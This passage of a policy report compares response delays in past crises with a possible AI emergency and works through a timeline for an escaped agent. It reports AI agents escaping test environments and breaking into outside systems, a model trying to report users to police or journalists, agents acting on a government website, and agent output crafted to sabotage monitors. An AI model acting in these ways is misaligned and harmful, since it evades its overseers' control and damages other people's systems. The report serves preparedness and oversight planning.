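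A shortage of money or staff should mostly lengthen delivery, because too few people or machines are available to carry out a decision. Delivery was the longest lag only for American 11, which is consistent with a shortage because NORAD had closed most of its alert bases since the Cold War. Thin staffing also contributed to the CDC's faulty kit and FEMA's weakness. A shortage explains less about the CIA, where the Counterterrorist Center had escaped the budget cuts made elsewhere in the agency. More employees would not have made Broderick telephone Chertoff, and OpenAI had the money for a very expensive review while Australia waited for a warning.

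### The crises nobody investigates

Inquiries study failures, which makes ordinary practices look more dangerous than they are. Suppose officials confirm 1,000 alarming reports before passing them on, and the delay leads to disaster twice. Investigators who examine only the two disasters will find the practice in both and miss the 998 cases in which it led to no disaster. Two disasters could still outweigh the practice's benefits, but judging that requires counting the false alarms it stopped.

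Such successes are seldom recorded in detail. Investigators spent far more effort on the one report that the CIA's bin Laden unit held back than on the many it sent. In July 1976, the CDC looked into reports of swine flu in Manila, Taiwan and elsewhere, and every lead proved false, according to the *Swine Flu Chronology*. Officials would have frightened people for nothing if they had announced those reports before checking them.

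Comparing two responses to the same emergency reduces this bias. Boston and Cleveland had the same protocol on the same morning, and the United States and South Korea authorised their first coronavirus tests on the same day. These pairs are better evidence than a list of failures that share a feature, but they are few and imperfectly matched. South Korea had learned from a recent epidemic, and Mississippi, unlike Louisiana, did not have to evacuate a flooded city.

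The few quick decisions may also look wiser than they were because they turned out well. If two aircraft had collided after Sliney ordered planes to land, investigators might have asked why he had not consulted his superiors.

### The 1976 swine flu programme

The swine flu scare of 1976 shows how a government can act too fast. That January, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a respiratory disease, and one died on February 4. By February 13 the CDC had confirmed that some of them had a swine influenza virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests indicated that it had infected more than 200 recruits.

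On March 13 David Sencer, the CDC's director, finished a memo recommending vaccination for every American. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on March 24, 40 days after the CDC confirmed the virus, and Congress approved $135 million for it within three weeks. Measured by the five lags, the response was excellent, but the pandemic never came.

In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) attribute the hurry to the way vaccine was produced. Manufacturers grew it in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished that year's supply. They usually slaughtered their roosters at that point, and if they did so, they could not resume production for several months.

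The programme had four manufacturers, which protected it from some failures. Parke-Davis used the wrong virus to make two million doses, a mistake the other three did not make. But all four depended on insurers, who refused to cover claims over the vaccine. In August, Congress had to make the federal government responsible for such claims. By then the programme was more than two months behind schedule.

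Vaccinations began on October 1 and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. In November, doctors in Minnesota found a case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, in a vaccinated patient. By December 14 the CDC knew of 54 cases in ten states, 30 of them in people vaccinated during the month before their symptoms began. Officials suspended the programme on December 16, two weeks after the CDC started to investigate. The delay was short partly because officials had set up a system to look for side effects.

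About 450 people developed the syndrome after vaccination, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine ‘Fiasco’*. The CDC now estimates the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. That risk would have been worth taking in a severe pandemic, but without one the vaccine had almost no benefit. A CDC official also blamed the programme for a rise in measles, saying it had diverted resources from other vaccinations.

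*Reflections*, a chapter of a later study of the programme, traces the mistake to Sencer's memo, which set one two-week deadline for two decisions. The government had to decide quickly whether to make the vaccine, but it could have decided later whether to give it to everyone. It could have stored the vaccine and set a trigger for using it, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Leading sceptics in state health departments claimed they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months if the virus had reappeared.

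If the scientists who advised Ford reasoned as one of them, Reuel Stallones, described, they had little reason to consider this option. He laid out four possible outcomes, depending on whether a pandemic came and whether the government had a vaccination programme. Only a pandemic without a programme counted as avoidable harm. A programme without a pandemic, which is what happened, counted as harmless.

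Sencer and J. Donald Millar, who helped run the programme, still defended it 30 years later. They feared that a pandemic would spread faster than officials could organise vaccinations, and wrote that it was "better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction". But they conceded that the decision to begin vaccinating based on the Fort Dix outbreak deserved serious debate.

Their argument strongly supports making the vaccine, but its support for using it is much weaker. The first injections came more than seven months after the virus was identified, and in that time the CDC found no outbreak beyond Fort Dix. Russell Alexander, a member of its advisory committee, had suggested in May that the final decision to vaccinate might wait for further outbreaks. Officials had not agreed on what evidence would change their minds, so Ford had no clear point at which to stop.

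## Which delays would recur in a sudden AI emergency

By the end of November 2026, the main American preparations for an AI emergency were voluntary guidance for companies, a new White House task force and an unfinished revision of the plan for major cyberattacks. Five of the six causes of delay are already visible in these arrangements. Nobody can judge the sixth, officials' habit of applying stricter standards than the law requires, until officials have to use emergency powers.

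### Evidence inside private companies

Before September 11, the CIA held information that the FBI needed. In an AI emergency, the barrier to sharing information would probably be between a company and the government. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that AI companies know far more than the government about how their models work and fail. In November 2025 the government still depended largely on what these companies chose to share. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let government staff test their models before release, but it was unclear how much Google and xAI were sharing.

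Companies have reasons not to share information about risks. Anthropic drew criticism when it disclosed that one of its models, in certain tests, often tried to report users' misconduct to the police or journalists. Some competitors' models did the same in later tests. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to help the government assess whether its models could assist with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because cooperating might expose it to liability and regulation. A law that protected companies when they shared cybersecurity information lapsed in September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it a month later.

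A California law from September 2025 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical incidents to the state's emergency services. But federal agencies would lead the response to a national emergency, and they would still need the state or the company to tell them about an incident.

Investigators will also want records that companies have good reason to protect. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's 2026 workshop said that the prompts, outputs and logs used to explain an agent's behaviour may contain users' sensitive information. A company's lawyers could take days to decide what to release unless they had decided this in advance.

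### Waiting to be sure

NIST, NSA and CISA published their recommended practices on October 16, 2026. National Law Review reports that the agencies advise companies to have people verify the key facts of an incident and to cross-check those facts with AI models from a different family. Checking is sensible because a faulty agent's account of its own actions may be wrong. But it leads to the delay of confirmation before escalation if the company finishes checking before it warns anyone, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

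The government's scale for cyber incidents could encourage the same habit. Matthews describes its six levels, from white to black, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. White covers unconfirmed or insignificant incidents, so an unverified report of an agent spreading through hospital networks could start at the same level as a trivial fault. NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores for AI control incidents among the areas that need future work.

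A reporting deadline would limit the wait. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Before releasing a model, a developer would set out its case that the model did not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, so the developer would have to report a failed safeguard even if nobody had been harmed. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* explains that a narrow definition of an incident misses threats, a wide one creates unnecessary work, and a complicated one takes too long to apply.

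In 2022 Congress passed a law that would require operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had happened. But the requirement needs a detailed rule to take effect, and that rule was still under White House review on November 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Companies had objected to its scope, its cost and its overlap with other reporting duties. The final rule will determine which organisations must report, and these may not include AI developers.

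### Powers that do not quite fit

The government has many emergency powers, but few seem to suit an AI emergency, judging by CNAS's list. A president who declares a national emergency can activate more than 130 other powers. The one used most often, which covers international transactions, applies only to threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad, so a runaway AI agent in California might not qualify. The Defense Production Act gives the president broad control over domestic industry, but its key provisions had expired when CNAS was writing.

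CISA can act faster because it can issue an emergency directive on reasonable suspicion of a serious threat. In 2024 it gave civilian agencies two days to disconnect a vulnerable product from their networks. However, these directives bind only civilian federal agencies and the companies that run systems for them, not the military, the intelligence agencies or the rest of the private sector.

None of these powers clearly lets the government order an American company to switch off its own model after an accident. Before September 11 and during Katrina, officials applied limits that the law did not contain. In an AI emergency, the law itself could be unclear, and officials would spend time consulting lawyers even if they were willing to take risks. CNAS recommends that officials write playbooks in advance, listing the powers available in each scenario and the decision makers who need to be informed.

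### Waiting for a report

After Katrina, FEMA waited for Louisiana to ask for help. In an AI emergency, federal agencies might have to wait for a company to tell them that anything had happened. The October practices recommend that companies meet any legal duty to report to CISA and law enforcement, and then voluntarily share details of the agent's behaviour with NIST and the NSA. The organisations an agent has entered may be unable to report it, because they may not have noticed it.

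Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2024 that the government actively look for warning signs. Officials would regularly interview employees at leading AI companies and station inspectors there, as regulators do at nuclear power plants. The government would also run a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, so that worried employees would know whom to call.

A new White House task force is considering mandatory reporting, which would replace part of the voluntary system. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the task force. To show why mandatory reporting might be needed, he cited Anthropic's agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Clayton said the government had immediately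 told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. Officials did not wait for those organisations to ask, but they could act only once they knew about the problem.

### One company's evidence and too few experts

After an incident, the developer may be the only organisation with the model, the full logs and staff who know how the agent usually behaves. The government would then rely on the developer alone for information about the developer's own failure.

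In 2023, Chinese state-backed hackers got into American officials' e-mail accounts through Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft publicly gave the wrong cause. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, investigated and blamed a series of avoidable errors by the company, but it didn't publish its findings until April 2024, almost a year after the breach. The board completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. CNAS wants a similar but full-time board for AI, with the power to compel companies to hand over evidence. Its investigations could prevent a second emergency but would probably be too slow to help with the first.

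Faster independent help is scarce. Critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, to test their models and respond to incidents (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor agents during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. If the monitor and the agent are versions of the same model, they could share faults.

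The government would also struggle to bring in its own experts. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a paper by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Institute for Law and AI, found that most of the relevant specialists work outside government and that even the quicker ways of hiring them routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year. Only US citizens can obtain clearances, which rules out many of the experts. Experts who work for AI companies often own shares in them, which creates a conflict of interest.

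If an agency began hiring an expert on the first day of a ten-week emergency, the emergency would probably end before the expert started work. The study's most ambitious proposal is a reserve corps of specialists whom the government would vet and train together in advance, so that it could call them up within days. A cheaper option is to sign contracts that keep experts on call. Either would shorten the delivery lag, but to investigate a company, the government would still need experts who did not work for it.

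### Who would be in charge

President Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists its other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group will review how agencies learn of AI break-ins and failures, and recommend how they could respond better, including with the powers they already have. It has 120 days to report, until early February 2027.

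The task force answers directly to the president and his chief of staff, so it could shorten the escalation lag. But Trump described its job as coordination, which leaves open who would give orders in an emergency. CISA is "nowhere to be seen" in the project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

CISA has also shrunk. MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats* reported in May that the agency had about 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. In October the agency announced that it would put less emphasis on planning for every kind of hazard and concentrate on the infrastructure whose failure would do the most harm (MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*). An AI agent that disrupted a power grid would get its attention, but one that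 spread through thousands of small organisations might not.

The government's plan for major cyberattacks, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, could settle who does what, but its revision has stalled. The plan dates from 2016, and a 2023 national strategy called for an update. CISA published a draft in December 2024 and took comments until February 2025. In November 2025, CNAS found that there was still no final version, and Matthews was still describing the draft a year later.

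Under the draft, the FBI would lead the investigation, CISA would give technical help to victims, intelligence officials would analyse the threat, and a coordinating group would bring the agencies together. These roles suit an attack by criminals or a foreign state. If an American company's malfunctioning agent causes the emergency, the most urgent task may be to make the company stop it, and none of the three roles clearly includes that. CNAS had recommended giving the NIST centre that tests AI models the lead on AI risks across the government. The centre has the technical knowledge but no obvious power to give orders to a company.

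Officials have started to rehearse their response to faster attacks. Michael Duffy, the government's acting chief information security officer, brought together more than 60 people from civilian agencies to talk it through, which he called a first for the government. He said they could no longer manage a huge incident by "sharing emails and phone calls and PDF files" (FedScoop's *White House looks to pilot AI, ‘empower CISOs’*). By October he was planning a second exercise (MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*).

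### What the preparedness studies rest on

The studies by Wasil and colleagues, CNAS and the two institutes all recommend establishing contacts, responsibilities and powers before a crisis. They use different kinds of evidence, and none could draw on a real AI emergency.

Wasil and colleagues wrote scenarios and asked how the government would detect and respond to each. They assumed, among other things, that AI could greatly speed up its own development and that developers might be unable to control their agents' goals. They claimed only that these assumptions were plausible. Scenarios can expose gaps but cannot show how likely an emergency is. Some of what they assumed has since become more credible. Johnson reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all said that their models escaped from tests in 2026 and broke into outside systems, although the known harm was far smaller than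 in the scenarios.

CNAS relied mainly on public documents and comparisons with earlier events, including September 11. Its account of existing laws and plans is useful, but some of it describes the situation in November 2025 and is now out of date. *Building AI Surge Capacity* has the strongest evidence because its question is narrower. Its researchers interviewed people in government, industry, universities and non-profit organisations and examined the hiring rules. Agencies hire people every day, so hiring delays are observable without a crisis. The researchers also cite Wasil and colleagues, so the agreement between the studies is slightly weaker evidence.

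CISA's exercises are another source of evidence. Its first AI exercise, in June 2024, included the FBI, the NSA, Microsoft, OpenAI and observers from four allied countries. That exercise and a second in September led to guidance on voluntary information sharing. An exercise can reveal a gap in authority, as Richard Clarke's did in 1998, but it reveals little about detection lag because the participants already know something is about to go wrong.

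### A worked clock

This scenario is invented, but its delays come from the earlier cases. An AI agent leaves a company's test environment at hour 0 and spreads through other organisations' systems without any of them noticing. Each step of the response has to wait for the one before.

| Step | Lag | Where the delay comes from | Hours | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company notices | Detection | OpenAI and the Medicare portal, up to 54 days | 1,296 | 1,296 |
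| The company warns the government | Escalation | OpenAI and the Medicare portal, at least 29 days | 696 | 1,992 |
| An official understands that it is an emergency | Recognition | Reports of the New Orleans levee breaches | 21 | 2,013 |
| Someone with power to act hears | Escalation | The same reports | 5½ | 2,018½ |
| The government orders containment | Authorisation | FEMA's buses | 36 | 2,054½ |
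| The order takes effect | Delivery | FEMA's buses | 30 | 2,084½ |

The response takes almost 87 days. The company accounts for 83 of them and the government for just under four, or 92½ hours.

If the agent needs ten weeks (1,680 hours) to do its harm, the response comes about 17 days too late. Detection is the longest lag and matters most. Eliminating every government delay would not make the response arrive in time, but cutting detection time by a third would, as would a company warning the government within ten days of noticing.

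With ten days (240 hours), the company has to improve both detection and reporting. The government's steps leave it 147½ hours, or about six days, to notice the agent and send a warning. The nine days OpenAI needed to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents would be too long. If the company matched the 48 hours OpenAI later claimed for its warning to New South Wales, containment would take effect before the end of the sixth day. A 72-hour reporting deadline would leave the company about three days to detect the agent, and a 24-hour deadline would leave about five.

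If only ten hours were available, instant detection and warning would not help if the government then took 92½ hours. Authorisation becomes the longest delay, but recognition and delivery would each take more than ten hours too. Somebody close to the agent has to be able to stop it without waiting for Washington. One remedy is standing advance authority, an order written beforehand that lets a named person or an automatic system act once an agreed trigger occurs. On November 30 CISA advised organisations to name the people authorised to contain an attack, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

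A ten-hour AI emergency could still leave time to act. On September 11, fighters reached Manhattan 71 minutes after the pilots of American 11 stopped responding. An equally fast response would leave almost nine of the ten hours. The fighters arrived that quickly because air traffic controllers were already watching the flight, their Boston center called the military directly, and armed aircraft were waiting.

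The clock is crude. It uses some of the longest delays in the cases, so it is closer to a warning than a forecast. It also assumes the harm arrives all at once, though an agent would do damage as it spread. If the number of affected systems doubled every day, it would grow about 14-fold during the government's 92½ hours. Anyone who saved a day at any step would halve the final number.

### Where the comparison with past crises fails

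The most important difference is that stopping an AI system may require very little physical effort. FEMA had to find hundreds of buses and drivers, but a company that runs an agent on its own computers can cut it off from one place. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that companies build ways to block or terminate agents quickly. The October practices also call for automatically stopping any agent involved in an incident and pausing similar ones. The delivery lag could then shrink from days to seconds.

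This works only while the company controls the model. An agent that copied its weights to another organisation's computers could keep running after its developer had shut down all of the developer's own machines. Anyone can run a model whose weights are public, and CNAS considers it virtually impossible to withdraw such a model after its release. CISA's November alert concerns attackers who use AI tools to automate their break-ins. The agency had responded to many of these incidents but did not give a number. The attackers may be using several models, so there may be no single company to call.

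AI could also help responders shorten detection and recognition, because software can read logs and sort reports much faster than the staff who check an inbox once a day. One American intelligence agency wants systems that respond to malicious activity within microseconds, according to ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape* (2026). Some of the optimism comes from companies that sell these tools, and attackers have access to AI too. According to the October practices, an agent's output may also contain material designed to sabotage the system monitoring it. Faster analysis would not shorten an authorisation lag if officials still disagreed about who could give the order.

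Unlike a hurricane, a hostile state or criminal group could exploit a government's delays. It might attack on a weekend, when fewer senior officials are working, or stay just below the threshold that triggers an automatic response. It could also fake an incident to trick a company into shutting down a service its customers need. Publishing the triggers in detail would help attackers avoid them or set them off, but keeping them secret would make it harder for agencies and companies to rehearse together.

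False alarms could therefore be damaging. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations that cannot tell how far an incident has spread may suspend whole systems unnecessarily (Japan AISI). Hurried repairs can also cause harm. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, told Matthews that updates released too quickly had contributed to a recent series of outages.

Pausing one test run delays a company's research, so a single unexplained connection to an outside website may be enough reason to pause it. Switching off a model that hospitals, banks and government offices use every day could itself cause an emergency, so the person with authority to do that should need stronger evidence and have a way to restore the service quickly if the alarm proves false.
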